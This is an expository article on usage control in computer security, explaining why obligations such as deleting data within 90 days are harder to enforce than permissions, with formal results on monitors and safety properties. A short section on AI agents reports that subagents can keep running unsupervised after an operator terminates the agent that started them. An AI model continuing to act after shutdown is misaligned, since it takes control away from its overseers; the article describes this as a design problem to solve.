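# Why obligations are harder to enforce than permissions in usage control

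## From controlling access to controlling use

Usage control is the part of computer security that governs what someone does with data after receiving it. It extends access control, the older practice of deciding who may open a file or use a system. Under a usage control policy, a film distributor can let a customer play a film three times, and a hospital can share patient files for research only. The provider is the party that hands over data, access or a task and sets conditions on its use, and the recipient is the party bound by those conditions. The provider can check some conditions before handing anything over, and it grants or refuses permission based on them. An obligation is an agreed condition about what happens afterwards, such as deleting the data by a certain date. Computer scientists know well how to enforce permissions, but they have had trouble with obligations since the early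 2000s.

*On Obligations* (Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, 2005) uses an example of two government agencies. Agency A keeps a database of sensitive information about citizens, such as medical records, criminal records and tax statements. Agency B asks for one record, and A's policy attaches three conditions. B must hold the role of statistician, A must notify the citizen immediately after the access, and B must delete the record within 90 days. A can check B's role in its own files before sending the record, and it can notify the citizen itself. But B deletes the record on its own computers, up to three months later, and A can neither see nor operate those computers.

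### How access control works

An access decision starts when a subject (a person, or a program acting for one) asks to perform an action, such as reading, on an object, such as a file. The reference monitor, or "the monitor" for short, receives the request and decides whether to allow it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, contains an early statement of the idea. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it worried that one of them might write a program to seize control of the machine. Anderson's panel proposed that the system check every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of authorised references. The access matrix presents this list as a table, with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and in each cell the actions that subject may perform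 on that object, such as read, write or execute.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The panel then assessed GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran in a mode that suspended this check. The system also had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to test exhaustively.

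Later systems divide the monitor's work between two components. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), an industry standard for writing access policies, calls them the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. The decision point evaluates the policy and returns a decision. The enforcement point sits in front of the resource, requests the decision and carries it out. An organisation can write a policy once and apply it at its web server, its mail system and its remote-access gateway.

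The draft successor to that standard, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), gives a small example. Medi Corp's only rule is that anyone with an email address in its domain may do anything. Bart Simpson, whose address is at simpsons.com, asks to read his Medi Corp medical record. The decision point receives his address, the location of the file and the word "read", and finds that the rule does not cover him. It returns "NotApplicable", and an enforcement point that denies by default refuses the request. All the information the decision depends on exists when he makes the request.

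Agency A can treat B's request the same way. Its decision point looks up B's role, finds "statistician", and permits the access. The enforcement point releases the record.

At that point A's monitor has nothing left to do. Kelbert (2016) observes in the doctoral dissertation *Data Usage Control for Distributed Systems* that access control's responsibility usually ends once it has granted access. Anderson's second requirement explains why, since a monitor controls only the references that pass through it. When a statistician at B opens the file on B's own server, B's operating system handles the reference and A's monitor is not involved. If A then removed B from its list of authorised users, B's later requests to A's database would fail, but B would still have the copy. A would also not know if B deleted the copy. In the model of Hilty and colleagues, the monitor can observe its own actions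 and the messages it exchanges with others, and deleting a file on someone else's disk sends no message.

### Two founding lines of work

Access control had a related weakness even within a single system. In the classic view, the system checks a request once, before granting access, and does not check again while the access lasts. Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu thought this a poor fit for online services that meter, bill and cut off their users. They introduced their notion of usage control in a 2002 paper and developed it in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004). They wanted one framework for three subjects that had grown up separately: access control, trust management (granting access to strangers based on digital credentials), and digital rights management (the technology publishers use to limit what buyers do with music and e-books). They also noticed that a customer who gives a company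 personal details wants some control over the company's copy, just as a publisher wants some control over the e-books it sells.

The letters in the model's name stand for the three things a decision may depend on. Authorizations are rules about attributes of the user and the object, such as a role or a security label. Obligations, in Park and Sandhu's sense, are things the user has to do before or during use, such as filling in a form before reading a company's white paper or keeping an advertisement on screen while logged in. Conditions are facts about the surroundings that the user does not control, such as the time of day or the load on the system.

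Besides adding more things to check, the model introduced two other features. The system can repeat its checks during use and cut off a user whose right is revoked partway through. Use can also change the attributes on which the next decision depends. For example, a listener's prepaid credit falls as the music plays, and playback stops when the credit reaches zero. Park and Sandhu counted the workable combinations of what the system checks, when it checks, and when it updates the attributes, and arrived at sixteen basic models.

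Park and Sandhu's model does not cover Agency B's duty to delete the data within 90 days, because it ties every decision to a particular request for use. They deliberately left duties out, saying that including them would distract from the model's aim and complicate it. A footnote also excludes what they called global obligations, such as a library subscriber's obligation to file an evaluation report every month. Such a report affects later requests but not the current one. Hilty and colleagues read the model a little more generously, as covering obligations that have a time limit and that the monitor can observe. On either reading, the model could require B to sign an undertaking before the release and could end B's live session with A's database, but a deletion due on day 90 is not tied to any request or session.

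Controlling a copy on the recipient's machine would require a monitor on that machine. Park and Sandhu acknowledged this but left the monitor's design to others. The second line of work began from that problem. In *Distributed Usage Control*, Pretschner, Hilty and Basin (2006) assumed some form of access control and asked how a recipient may, must and must not use the data once it has them. They modelled a network of devices and information systems that cannot look inside one another, each of which can be a provider at one moment and a recipient at the next. For example, a mobile phone sends its location to the phone network, which passes it to a company that offers a location-based service. If the subscriber wants the location deleted after use, the network has to impose that condition on the company, because the phone has no dealings with the company.

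According to Pretschner and colleagues, what a provider can do about a copy on someone else's machine depends on what it has installed or can find out there. If the machine runs software that the provider trusts, the software can hold the recipient to the condition. If the provider can only learn of a breach afterwards, it can still respond. The researchers compared this to police who cannot stop motorists from driving through a red light but can use cameras to fine those who do. In the remaining cases the provider has only the recipient's promise and perhaps the chance to send a reminder. The researchers expected the first working systems to appear in fairly controlled settings, such as banks, supermarket chains, armed forces and public administrations, partly because some recipients there would break conditions by accident. Enforcement is much easier when breaches are accidental, but that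 will not be the case everywhere.

### Stating a policy and enforcing it

Checking whether a recipient has kept to a policy requires a description of what happened. In usage control, this description is called a trace, the sequence of events in a system. *A Policy Language for Distributed Usage Control* (Hilty, Pretschner and colleagues, 2007) defines a trace as a function that assigns to each point in time the set of events that occur then. If one step lasts a minute and a customer watches a film for three minutes, the trace contains a "start" event followed by two "ongoing" events. A policy is a set of logical formulas, each true or false of a given trace, and a trace satisfies the policy when it satisfies every obligation in it.

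With one step per day, the rule about agency B's copy of the record $d_1$ comes out in the notation of Hilty and colleagues as

$$@_B[F^{\leq 90}\,\mathrm{del}(d_1)]$$

The symbol $@_B$ places the event at agency B, and $F^{\leq 90}$ abbreviates a long "or": B deletes the record now, or one day from now, or two, and so on up to 90. A trace in which A releases the record on day 0 and B deletes it on day 40 satisfies the formula, while one in which B keeps the record for a year does not. The formula is also satisfied if B sends a copy to a third agency on day 10 and deletes its own on day 40, because it concerns only B's deletion. To forbid such transfers, A needs a second rule.

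So A can state what it wants in one line and can check any complete trace to see whether B complied. Pretschner and colleagues call a requirement enforceable if some mechanism can ensure that every possible run of the system satisfies it, and enforced if that mechanism is in place. If B deletes the record on day 40 only because its staff are conscientious, the trace satisfies the policy, but the policy has not been enforced. To enforce it, A needs a way to rule out every trace that violates it, but when A decides on B's request, the relevant part of the trace does not exist yet. Even later, A sees only part of the trace, since it includes events on B's machines.

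In *Mechanisms for Usage Control* (2008), Pretschner, Hilty and colleagues distinguished two kinds of event in a trace, what a user attempts and what then happens. An enforcement mechanism on the recipient's side acts between the attempt and the outcome. It can block, delay or alter the attempted use, or add an event that nobody requested. In one example, a customer tries to play a song without having paid, and the mechanism substitutes a lower-quality version. The researchers conceded that no such mechanism catches everything, since a recipient can always photograph the screen.

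A system can also enforce one stated policy in several ways. The Technical University of Munich's *Overview* of this research gives the rule "do not send non-anonymized data without notifying an admin". A system could implement it by blocking such data, by anonymising the data before they leave, or by notifying the administrator each time. All three satisfy the rule, but they have different effects on a member of staff who has to send a report by a deadline. For the 90-day rule, A has fewer choices. Hilty and colleagues settled on an outside audit after the deadline, with a penalty if the record is still there.

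Over the following decade the same group put monitors into Linux, Windows, Android and the Firefox browser. They soon found that data rarely exist as one object. A picture downloaded from the web exists as network packets, as part of the page in the browser's memory, as pixels on the screen and as a file in the cache, and a rule about the picture has to cover all of them. Kelbert extended the work to several machines, so that a system could enforce a rule such as "at most two clerks may hold a local copy of this contract" without a central server. Kelbert acknowledged that the "Achilles heel" of such infrastructures is that the monitors have to run on the recipient's computers, where the recipient may tamper with them.

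Blocking also caused practical problems. The Munich group reported that programs often crashed when a monitor refused a request, because their developers had never planned for a refusal, and that users who dislike being stopped tend to look for ways round the controls. The group moved towards detecting breaches and holding people to account for them. Interest in usage control has nevertheless persisted. In *Specifying a Usage Control System*, Schöpp, Xu and colleagues (2023) attribute the need for it to privacy regulation, to demands that organisations keep control of their data, and to "zero trust" networks, in which a machine is not trusted merely because it is inside the network.

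### Tasks handed to AI agents

The same question now arises when AI agents delegate work. An agent working on a large task can start other agents, called subagents, and give each of them part of the work and some of its own access. The first agent is then a provider and the subagent a recipient. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) models this on contract law, where delegating means transferring duties, and concedes that limiting which resources an agent can reach is easier than limiting everything it might do. Much of the engineering therefore concerns permissions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), for instance, recommends that agents receive access to sensitive systems only when they need it and only for as long as the immediate task lasts.

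A subagent can also have obligations to its provider, such as submitting a report, deleting its working files, or stopping work when told to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how, without a mechanism to enforce the obligation to stop, subagents keep running with nobody in charge after an operator terminates the supervising agent that started them.

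## What separates a permission from an obligation

Agency A decides on Agency B's request at one moment. Some conditions in A's policy concern that moment or the time before it, and the rest concern the time afterwards. Hilty and colleagues base their definitions on this difference.

A permission is a decision that a requested action may go ahead. In one model, the monitor gives permission by performing the action $\mathrm{authorize}(B, d_1)$, which includes sending the record $d_1$ to B. A provision is a condition about the past or present that must hold before the monitor gives permission, such as B having the role of statistician. An obligation is an agreed condition about what happens after permission is given.

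The definition includes the word "agreed" because a statement about the future binds nobody by itself. "B deletes the record within 90 days" is only a description until something commits B to it, such as B's own promise or a law that covers every party in the system. The researchers took the terms "provision" and "obligation" from earlier work, where both meant actions. They widened both terms from "action" to "condition" so that a lasting state, such as the record staying under a certain level of protection, can also be an obligation.

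An obligation is either a duty, which requires someone to do something by a deadline or when an event triggers it, or a restriction, which requires someone to refrain from something. "Delete after 30 days" is a duty, and "do not distribute" is a restriction. In *Formal Analyses of Usage Control Policies*, Pretschner, Rüesch and colleagues similarly divide obligations into actions the recipient must perform and limits on how the recipient may use the data.

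### The decision rule

Hilty and colleagues write a policy as a set of decision rules, each with the form

$$@_r[\mathrm{authorize}(s,d)] \Rightarrow (p_1 \wedge \dots \wedge p_m \wedge o_1 \wedge \dots \wedge o_n)$$

Here $r$ is the monitor, $s$ is whoever asks for access and $d$ is the data. If the monitor authorises the access, then every provision $p$ holds and every obligation $o$ holds. For the record $d_1$, the rule is

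$$@_A[\mathrm{authorize}(B,d_1)] \Rightarrow \big(@_A[\mathrm{role}(B,\mathrm{statistician})] \wedge @_A[X\,\mathrm{snd}(\mathrm{Owner},\mathrm{released}(d_1,B))] \wedge @_B[F^{\leq 90}\,\mathrm{del}(d_1)]\big)$$

The symbol $X$ means "at the next step". With one step per day, the middle part requires A to tell the citizen, called Owner, about the release by the following day. The notation also makes it easy to tell provisions from obligations, because only obligations contain symbols that refer to the future, such as $X$ or $F^{\leq 90}$.

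Under a permission, A may release the record only if the conditions hold, but A does not have to release it whenever they do. For example, B may not have asked for it.

Hilty and colleagues point out that a monitor could never decide by applying the rule literally, because checking the right-hand side would require knowing the full, possibly infinite course of events. In a working system, they have the monitor authorise the access exactly when all the provisions hold and the requester has accepted the obligations.

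Acceptance is a message from B to A, so A can check that it has arrived. A thus replaces a condition about what B will do with a provision about what B has promised. B can send the same message whether it intends to delete the record or keep it.

### When a party breaks an obligation

A party breaks an obligation at the first moment when no possible future could satisfy it. Hilty and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that a recipient $s$ must send the monitor a message $m$ within three time steps of receiving some data. The monitor releases the data at $t_0$. If $s$ has sent nothing by $t_2$, it has not yet broken the rule, because it can still send the message at $t_3$. If $t_3$ also passes without a message, $s$ is in breach from $t_4$ onwards, and sending the message at $t_5$ does not undo the breach.

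Under this definition, B's intentions do not matter before the deadline. If B decides on day 1 never to delete the record, it is not in breach on day 60, because it could still change its mind. A has no grounds for a penalty until day 90 has passed.

Restrictions work the other way round. If B must not pass the record on for 30 days, B can break the restriction on the first day but can't be sure of having kept it until the last day ends. If the restriction is permanent, B can break it on any day and never finishes keeping it.

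A duty without a deadline cannot be broken under this definition. If B has to delete the record "at some point", it could always still do so later. Computer scientists call such requirements liveness properties. Hilty and colleagues deliberately left them out of their policy language, reasoning that a practical privacy rule sets a time limit.

Each release also needs its own deadline. If B receives the same record in January and again in March, A has to know which release started which 90-day period. The researchers therefore assume that each authorisation happens only once, with a separate copy of the rule for each release. They also concede that a running monitor could not use the formal version of their definition, because it refers to a fixed, complete history of the system. They assume an auditor could apply a version that works as events unfold, but they do not define it.

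### Four classes of obligation

Hilty and colleagues classify obligations by time and by whether the monitor can observe what they concern. A bounded obligation, such as the 90-day rule, can be written out as a finite list of steps. An unending obligation applies at every step from now on, or until some event that may never come. The monitor can observe only its own state, actions and messages.

| | Observable to the monitor | Not observable to the monitor |
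|---|---|---|
| **Bounded** | Class I: pay a fee within a set number of days; do not access the data for a set number of days | Class II: delete the data within a set number of days; do not redistribute them for a set number of days |
| **Unending** | Class III: request the data afresh at least every so many days | Class IV: use only for statistical analysis; do not distribute further; report each use immediately |

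Duties and restrictions appear on both sides of the table. "Report each use immediately" is placed where it is because A can observe reports but not the uses themselves. If no report arrives, A cannot tell whether B has used the data without reporting the use or has not used the data at all.

The two-agency example has six requirements, numbered R1 to R6. The first three are the ones for the record $d_1$, and the other three govern $d_2$, a second record about the same citizen.

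| Requirement | Placement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| R1: B has the role of statistician | Provision | A keeps B's role in its own files |
| R2: A notifies the citizen immediately after the access | Class I | A performs the action itself, by a set time |
| R3: B deletes $d_1$ within 90 days | Class II | There is a deadline, but A cannot observe the deletion |
| R4: B has a high trust level | Provision | A keeps B's trust level in its own files |
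| R5: B notifies the citizen immediately after the access | Class II | There is a deadline, but the message goes from B to the citizen |
| R6: B's copy of $d_2$ is never more than 30 days old | Class III and Class IV | A can observe B's requests for new copies, but not what B does with them |

R2 and R5 require nearly the same message to the same citizen at the same time. They fall into different classes only because A sends one and B sends the other. If A changed R5 so that B had to send the notice through A, R5 would move to Class I.

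R6 needed more work because it describes the state of B's copy without specifying who has to do what. For B to get a fresh copy, B has to request it, A has to grant the request and send the data, and B has to replace its old copy. Because B cannot be held responsible for A's part, the researchers split the requirement into two obligations on B: to request $d_2$ at least every 30 days, and to update its copy whenever a new one arrives. If B sent every request on time but never opened the files it received, A's records would look the same as if B had complied. The split also changes the rule slightly, because if A stops answering, B's copy can grow older than 30 days without B being in breach.

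### The same words in other systems

Writers on access and usage control don't all mean the same thing by "obligation" and "duty". In UCON, the model by Park and Sandhu, clicking "Accept" on a licence agreement before entering a web portal counts as an obligation. Hilty and colleagues would call it a provision. Park and Sandhu noted the mismatch, and matched other people's "provision" to their own "pre-obligation", and obligations that fall due after access to the global obligations they had left out of their model. They used "duty" for something a person owes because of their position, whether or not they ask for access, such as a software developer's weekly progress report.

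In the XACML standard, an obligation is an instruction to the enforcement point. For example, the decision point may return "Permit" with an instruction to send an email. OASIS requires the enforcement point to refuse access unless it understands and can carry out every such instruction. The standard describes the enforcement point as fulfilling the obligations before it lets the request through. A policy can also attach "advice", which the enforcement point may ignore. The OASIS draft of 2026 calls both "notices" but keeps the rule about refusing. In an early mailing-list discussion among the standard's developers, *The new advice "obligation"*, one participant called "obligation" "a bad choice of a term to start with".

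The standard does not define what any particular instruction means, so whoever writes the policy has to agree on the meaning with whoever runs the enforcement point. In *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, an exchange on the users' mailing list, someone gave the example of an obligation to send an email. The reply was that the policy's author could define it to mean that the system has queued the email, sent it, or received a digitally signed acknowledgement.

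The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) began as a language for digital rights management, and organisations now also use it for data licences and privacy policies. In *ODRL Information Model 2.2*, from the web standards body W3C, a rule is a permission, a prohibition or a duty. If a duty is attached to a permission, the recipient must perform it "as a pre-condition to be granted the Permission". In *Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2*, a paper for a W3C workshop in July 2026, Bonatti, Fornara and Harth point out that such a duty cannot express the rule that an organisation may collect personal data but must delete them within a month, because the deletion would have to come before the collection. They suggest that the phrase might instead mean that the recipient must agree to the duty beforehand and can perform it later. That would be the arrangement Hilty and colleagues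 describe, but the specification does not set out any such agreement. A 2026 draft on ODRL's formal semantics from a W3C community group lists four possible meanings of "duty": an obligation, a condition, a consequence or a remedy.

How a rule is classified depends heavily on the vocabulary. In an example from the OASIS draft, a physician may write to a patient's record, provided that the patient gets an email about it. The following table shows how each system classifies that rule and the 90-day deletion rule.

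| System | The patient gets an email | B deletes the record within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Hilty and colleagues | A provision if the email has to go out before the write; a Class I obligation if the hospital's monitor sends it afterwards; Class II if the physician does | A Class II obligation |
| UCON | An obligation, if someone sends the email before or during the write | Outside the core models |
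| XACML | An obligation on the enforcement point | An obligation only if the enforcement point can carry it out |
| ODRL | A duty that someone performs before the write | Not expressible as a duty attached to a permission |

If A wrote "delete the record from B's computers on day 90" as an XACML obligation, A's enforcement point would be unable to do it and so would have to refuse B's request. A could avoid the refusal by changing the obligation to something the enforcement point can do, such as "record that B has promised to delete", but the enforcement point would then be recording a promise instead of deleting the record.

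Even within one vocabulary, a policy's author can often choose how to classify a rule. Park and Sandhu, who did not aim for airtight boundaries between their categories, wrote one hospital rule in three ways. The rule allows a junior doctor to operate only when a senior doctor is present. They wrote it as a condition, which the system checks by comparing the time with the duty roster; as an obligation, which a senior doctor fulfils by agreeing to be there; and as an authorisation, which depends on a list of on-duty senior doctors stored with the junior doctor's details.

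### Hard cases

"Pay before reading" is a provision, because the publisher can check whether the payment has arrived when the reader asks for the book. "Pay within 30 days of reading" is a Class I obligation, even though the reader pays the same sum to the same publisher. Under the second rule, the publisher will notice if the money doesn't arrive, but by then the reader has read the book.

The first rule does not specify how many readings a payment covers. Bonatti and colleagues found this gap in ODRL. Under the reading they formalised, performing a duty once allows any number of uses. That suits a website where people register once, but not pay-per-view. They also found that a time limit can attach to the wrong action. If visitors have to buy a ticket to enter a museum "on Sunday", ODRL does not settle whether Sunday is the day of the visit or the day of the purchase.

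A license may let a user play a song at most five times. If the song stays on the provider's server, every play is a new request, which the monitor permits only if the count of past plays is below five. The limit therefore works as a provision. ODRL expresses such limits as constraints, which compare the number of past uses with a maximum.

If the customer downloads the song, the same sentence is about what happens after the release, so it becomes an obligation, and specifically a restriction. In the policy language of Pretschner and colleagues, the restriction is

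$$\mathrm{repmax}(5,\ E_{\mathrm{fst}}(\mathrm{play}, \mathrm{song}))$$

The operator $\mathrm{repmax}$ limits how often something may happen over the indefinite future, and $E_{\mathrm{fst}}$ counts only the start of each play. Using $E_{\mathrm{all}}$ instead of $E_{\mathrm{fst}}$ would count every time step the song was playing, so the customer would get only five minutes of music if a step lasted a minute. The customer breaks the restriction at the start of the sixth play, but the provider's server has no record of it. A mechanism on the customer's device could block the sixth attempt, and for that device the limit would be a provision again. The classification therefore depends on which monitor checks the limit.

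Hilty and colleagues put the requirement "use only for statistics" in Class IV. It is easy to confuse with R1, which requires B to be a statistician. R1 concerns who receives the record, which A can check, but a statistician might also look up a neighbour. A monitor on B's computers would not fully solve the problem, because opening a file looks much the same whatever the reason. A provider can approximate the restriction with events that a monitor can recognise. The language of Pretschner and colleagues has an operator that permits only listed kinds of use on a given object, such as playing and printing. A could permit only the functions of a particular statistics program, but that would rule out some legitimate work and still allow misuse through a statistical query.

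**Delete when asked.** This duty has a trigger. It can follow the pattern that Hilty and colleagues used for the second half of R6:

$$@_B[G(\mathrm{rcv}(A, \mathrm{delete}(d)) \Rightarrow X\,\mathrm{del}(d))]$$

The symbol $G$ means "at every step from now on", so whenever B receives a request to delete $d$, it must delete $d$ at the next step. This duty belongs in Class IV because it never ends, as A may ask at any time, and because A cannot observe the deletion. If A never asks, B satisfies the duty by doing nothing. Without the deadline set by $X$, B could postpone every deletion indefinitely and never be in breach.

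A knows when the deadline starts because A sends the request. In the researchers' model, messages arrive instantly and never get lost. On a real network, the request might not reach B. B would then keep the record without being in breach, and A would not know whether the duty had been triggered.

### Provisions that are hard to check

Whether a condition is a provision or an obligation does not determine how hard it is to enforce. A can meet R2, an obligation, by building its monitor to send the notice, while some provisions are as hard to check as the deletion on B's disk.

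The clearest case is one of Park and Sandhu's examples, in which a surgeon may operate only if the patient has agreed to a consent form. The system checks only whether the patient agreed, so it gets the same result for a patient who understood the risks as for one who signed without reading or under pressure from a relative. If the hospital requires genuine consent, the condition is a provision because it concerns the present, but the monitor cannot observe it.

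Hilty and colleagues avoided this difficulty by restricting the provisions in a decision rule to observable ones, and left the others for future work. For consent, their model checks only whether it is on file when the monitor decides, not how it was obtained. In practice a signed form stands in for the patient's state of mind, much as B's promise stands in for the deletion. Even records of ordinary facts about people can be wrong. Park and Sandhu noted that any decision based on attributes such as roles needs a trusted, up-to-date source for them. If B's statistician moved to another department last week and nobody updated A's files, R1 will still appear to hold.

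A can settle a doubt about a permission before it releases a record, but not a doubt about an obligation. If A doubts that the citizen consented to the release, it can hold the record back and telephone the citizen. The citizen has already consented or not, so A loses only time by checking. If A doubts that B will delete the record, holding it back does not help, because B cannot delete a record it has not received.

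## Why a monitor that can only refuse cannot enforce a duty

Much of Agency A's difficulty so far comes from its monitor running on A's computers, where it cannot check B's disk. Suppose B let A install a second, tamper-proof monitor on B's machines, and every operation on the record had to pass through it. This monitor could refuse any attempt to open, copy or send the record. But if it can only refuse operations, it still cannot make B delete the record within 90 days.

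The argument for this has three premises:

1. The monitor acts only by refusing an action or stopping the system.
2. A recipient can break a duty by doing nothing while time passes.
3. The monitor cannot refuse the passing of time.

If B does nothing, the monitor has no action to refuse, and day 90 ends anyway. So the monitor cannot guarantee that B will perform the duty.

Computer scientists have proved an exact version of this argument. The proof depends on a definition of "enforce" that protects recipients who comply, and it covers only monitors that can do nothing but refuse.

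### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a system

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines monitors that watch each step a program is about to take and stop the program if the step would break the policy. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. Such a monitor has a record of the past but no information about the future, which limits the policies it can enforce.

Whether a trace satisfies the policy must depend on that trace alone. A ban on leaking a secret does not meet this requirement, because whether a program's output reveals the secret depends partly on what the program would have output if the secret had been different.

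A breach must also be permanent, so that no later steps can put it right. If the trace so far breaks the policy, the monitor has to stop the program at once, because the program might end there. Finally, every breach must show after a finite number of steps, or the monitor could never detect it.

A policy that passes all these tests is a safety property. Informally, it says that nothing bad ever happens. If $P$ is the set of traces that comply, $\sigma$ is a trace, and $\sigma_{\leq i}$ is its first $i$ events, then $P$ is a safety property when

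$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma_{\leq i}\,\tau \notin P$$

So if a trace breaks the policy, some finite opening stretch of it already breaks the policy, whatever events $\tau$ come next.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor has to remember only whether the program has read a file, and if so, it stops the program when it next tries to send a message. Ordinary access control is also a safety property, since the bad event is the forbidden access itself.

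Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. They cannot enforce every safety property, however.

### Duties without a deadline

A liveness property, in contrast to a safety property, is one where any finite trace can be extended into one that complies (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003, *Edit Automata*). Their example is a rule that a program must eventually release any resource it acquires. No finite trace breaks this rule, so a monitor never has grounds to stop the program.

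Schneider gives the example of a rule that once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can enforce this by refusing every other step, but the seller can comply by doing nothing at all. The customer would prefer a rule that payment guarantees service, which Schneider points out is not a safety property.

Méry and Merz, in *Event Systems and Access Control* (2006), apply the same division to whole policies, treating permissions and prohibitions as safety properties and obligations as liveness properties. In their example, a bank's client is obliged to pay loan instalments as long as money is due. On a strict reading, the client must eventually pay an instalment. On a weak reading, the obligation also ends if the debt disappears some other way, such as by early repayment. On either reading the client can always pay later, so Schneider's theorem rules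 out enforcement by refusal.

That settles the question only for duties without deadlines, and Agency B's duty has one. Méry and Merz remark that deadlines such as "before the end of the current month" may be more natural in some applications, but leave such deadlines aside.

### Duties with a deadline

A deadline turns a duty into a safety property. Deleting the data after day 90 does not repair the breach, so the breach is visible in a finite part of the trace, as the definition of safety requires. Schneider's theorem therefore does not rule out enforcing the rule with a monitor.

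Schneider ruled out that possibility with an example called Real-Time Availability, a rule that nobody may be denied the use of a resource for more than a set number of seconds. It is a safety property, since the bad event is a wait that exceeds the limit. To enforce it, the monitor would have to stop the trace from growing before the wait reaches the limit. Stopping the program ends the program's own events, but "the passage of time cannot be stopped", so the trace keeps growing as the seconds pass.

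If the limit counts the program's execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before the next step would exceed it. This does little for the person the rule was meant to help, who still does not get the resource.

### A login policy and a delivery policy

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned Schneider's observation about time into a general condition. They divide events into suppressible events, which a monitor can prevent, and events it can only observe. They call the suppressible ones "controllable". A clock tick is observable but not suppressible. For most parts of a computer system, the same is true of an administrator's decision to give someone a new role.

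They also follow Ligatti and colleagues, among others, in expecting an enforcement mechanism to be sound and transparent. A sound mechanism prevents every trace that breaks the policy, and a transparent one leaves alone every trace that complies. In the 90-day case, soundness protects the citizen whose record B holds, and transparency protects recipients who would have deleted the record on time.

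The example system has five kinds of event: a clock tick, a failure, a login, a request and a delivery. The monitor sees all of them, but it cannot prevent ticks or failures. The login policy forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. The delivery policy requires a delivery within three time units of every request, unless the system stops first. A failure or request can happen partway through a time unit, so only the fourth tick after it shows that three whole units have passed.

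| Policy | Event | Can the monitor prevent it? | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Failure | No | Starts counting ticks |
| Login | Login attempt, after two ticks | Yes | Refuses it |
| Login | Two more ticks | No | Counts them, reaching four |
| Login | Login attempt | Yes | Permits it |
| Delivery | Request | Yes | Permits it, since a delivery may follow |
| Delivery | Three ticks | No | Counts them; the policy still holds |
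| Delivery | Fourth tick | No | Detects a breach but cannot prevent it |

The login policy is enforceable because a login breaks it, and the monitor can refuse logins. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the ticks, but for this policy it only has to observe them. The delivery policy is not enforceable because a clock tick breaks it, and the monitor cannot prevent the tick.

No monitor that can only refuse actions can be both sound and transparent for the delivery policy. The trace "request, tick, tick, tick" complies, so a transparent monitor must allow it. The monitor cannot prevent another tick, so "request, tick, tick, tick, tick" can also happen. That trace breaks the policy, so the monitor is not sound.

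Both policies are safety properties in Schneider's sense, so Basin and colleagues tighten the definition. They require that the monitor be able to prevent the event that completes a violation, not only observe it. For the login policy, that event is a login, which the monitor can refuse, but for the delivery policy it is the fourth tick, which the monitor can only observe. Until that tick, the trace could still continue with a delivery and comply.

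Basin and colleagues prove that a policy is enforceable exactly when it meets this tighter definition, the empty trace complies, and a computer can tell whether any given finite trace is the beginning of one that complies. Schneider's earlier conditions were necessary but not sufficient.

Policy authors can also use this to test a policy before putting it into use. A simple policy can be drawn as a diagram of states, with an arrow for each event. If a tick leads directly from some reachable state to a breach, the policy is not enforceable. Basin and colleagues show that a computer can always carry out this test for policies with finitely many states and for policies in a temporal logic with time limits, although large policies can need impractical amounts of memory. For richer policies, whose state includes an unlimited stack of past events, no program can decide the question in every case.

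The 90-day rule has the same form as the delivery policy, with the record's release replacing the request, B's deletion replacing the delivery, and days replacing ticks. On the last day B could still delete the record, so a transparent monitor has no grounds to act, even though the next event may be midnight, when the deadline passes.

### Monitors that can add or hold back events

The first premise is that the monitor can only refuse an action or stop the program. Ligatti and colleagues studied monitors with more powers, treating each monitor as a machine that takes in the actions a program attempts and outputs the actions that actually happen. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, like Schneider's monitors. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, while an insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions. An edit automaton can halt the program, drop actions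 and add them.

How much the extra powers help depends on how strictly one interprets transparency. If the monitor must pass on each acceptable action before it looks at the next one, and the program might attempt any sequence of actions, all four machines can enforce only safety properties. Once the monitor has changed or held back an action, it can no longer pass on the original sequence action by action, even if that sequence turns out to comply.

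An edit automaton that may hold actions back and release them later can enforce any policy that a computer can check on a finite trace. It holds actions back until the sequence so far complies, then releases them all.

For example, in a simple market, anyone who takes apples must pay for them. If a customer tries to take apples before paying, the edit automaton holds that action back. If the customer pays next, it lets both actions through together. Otherwise it issues a warning and cancels the transaction. This in effect turns the duty to pay into a provision, because nobody gets apples until they have paid.

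Agency A cannot use this method for deletion, because B has to receive the record before it can delete it. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) quotes a similar example from later work by Ligatti and colleagues. A monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then suppress the email, because the recipient is outside the monitor's control and must receive the email before replying.

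The edit automata result also doesn't model real time. Its traces contain only the program's actions, and time limits appear as numbers of steps, such as releasing a resource within ten steps. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor may be unable to act in time in a real-time system, and may be unable to add some actions because it lacks a password or secret key.

Khoury and Hallé unify these models by asking separately, for each event, whether the monitor can prevent it and whether the monitor can cause it.

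| | The monitor can cause it | The monitor cannot cause it |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor can prevent it** | Opening a file | Receiving a user's input |
| **The monitor cannot prevent it** | A delay before the system processes a request | A clock tick |

In Schneider's model, the monitor can prevent any event but cannot cause one. In the model of Ligatti and colleagues, it can do both. In that of Basin and colleagues, it cannot cause events and can prevent only some of them. Khoury and Hallé show that giving a monitor more power over an event never shrinks the set of policies it can enforce. A monitor that can only observe events can enforce only policies that no trace could violate.

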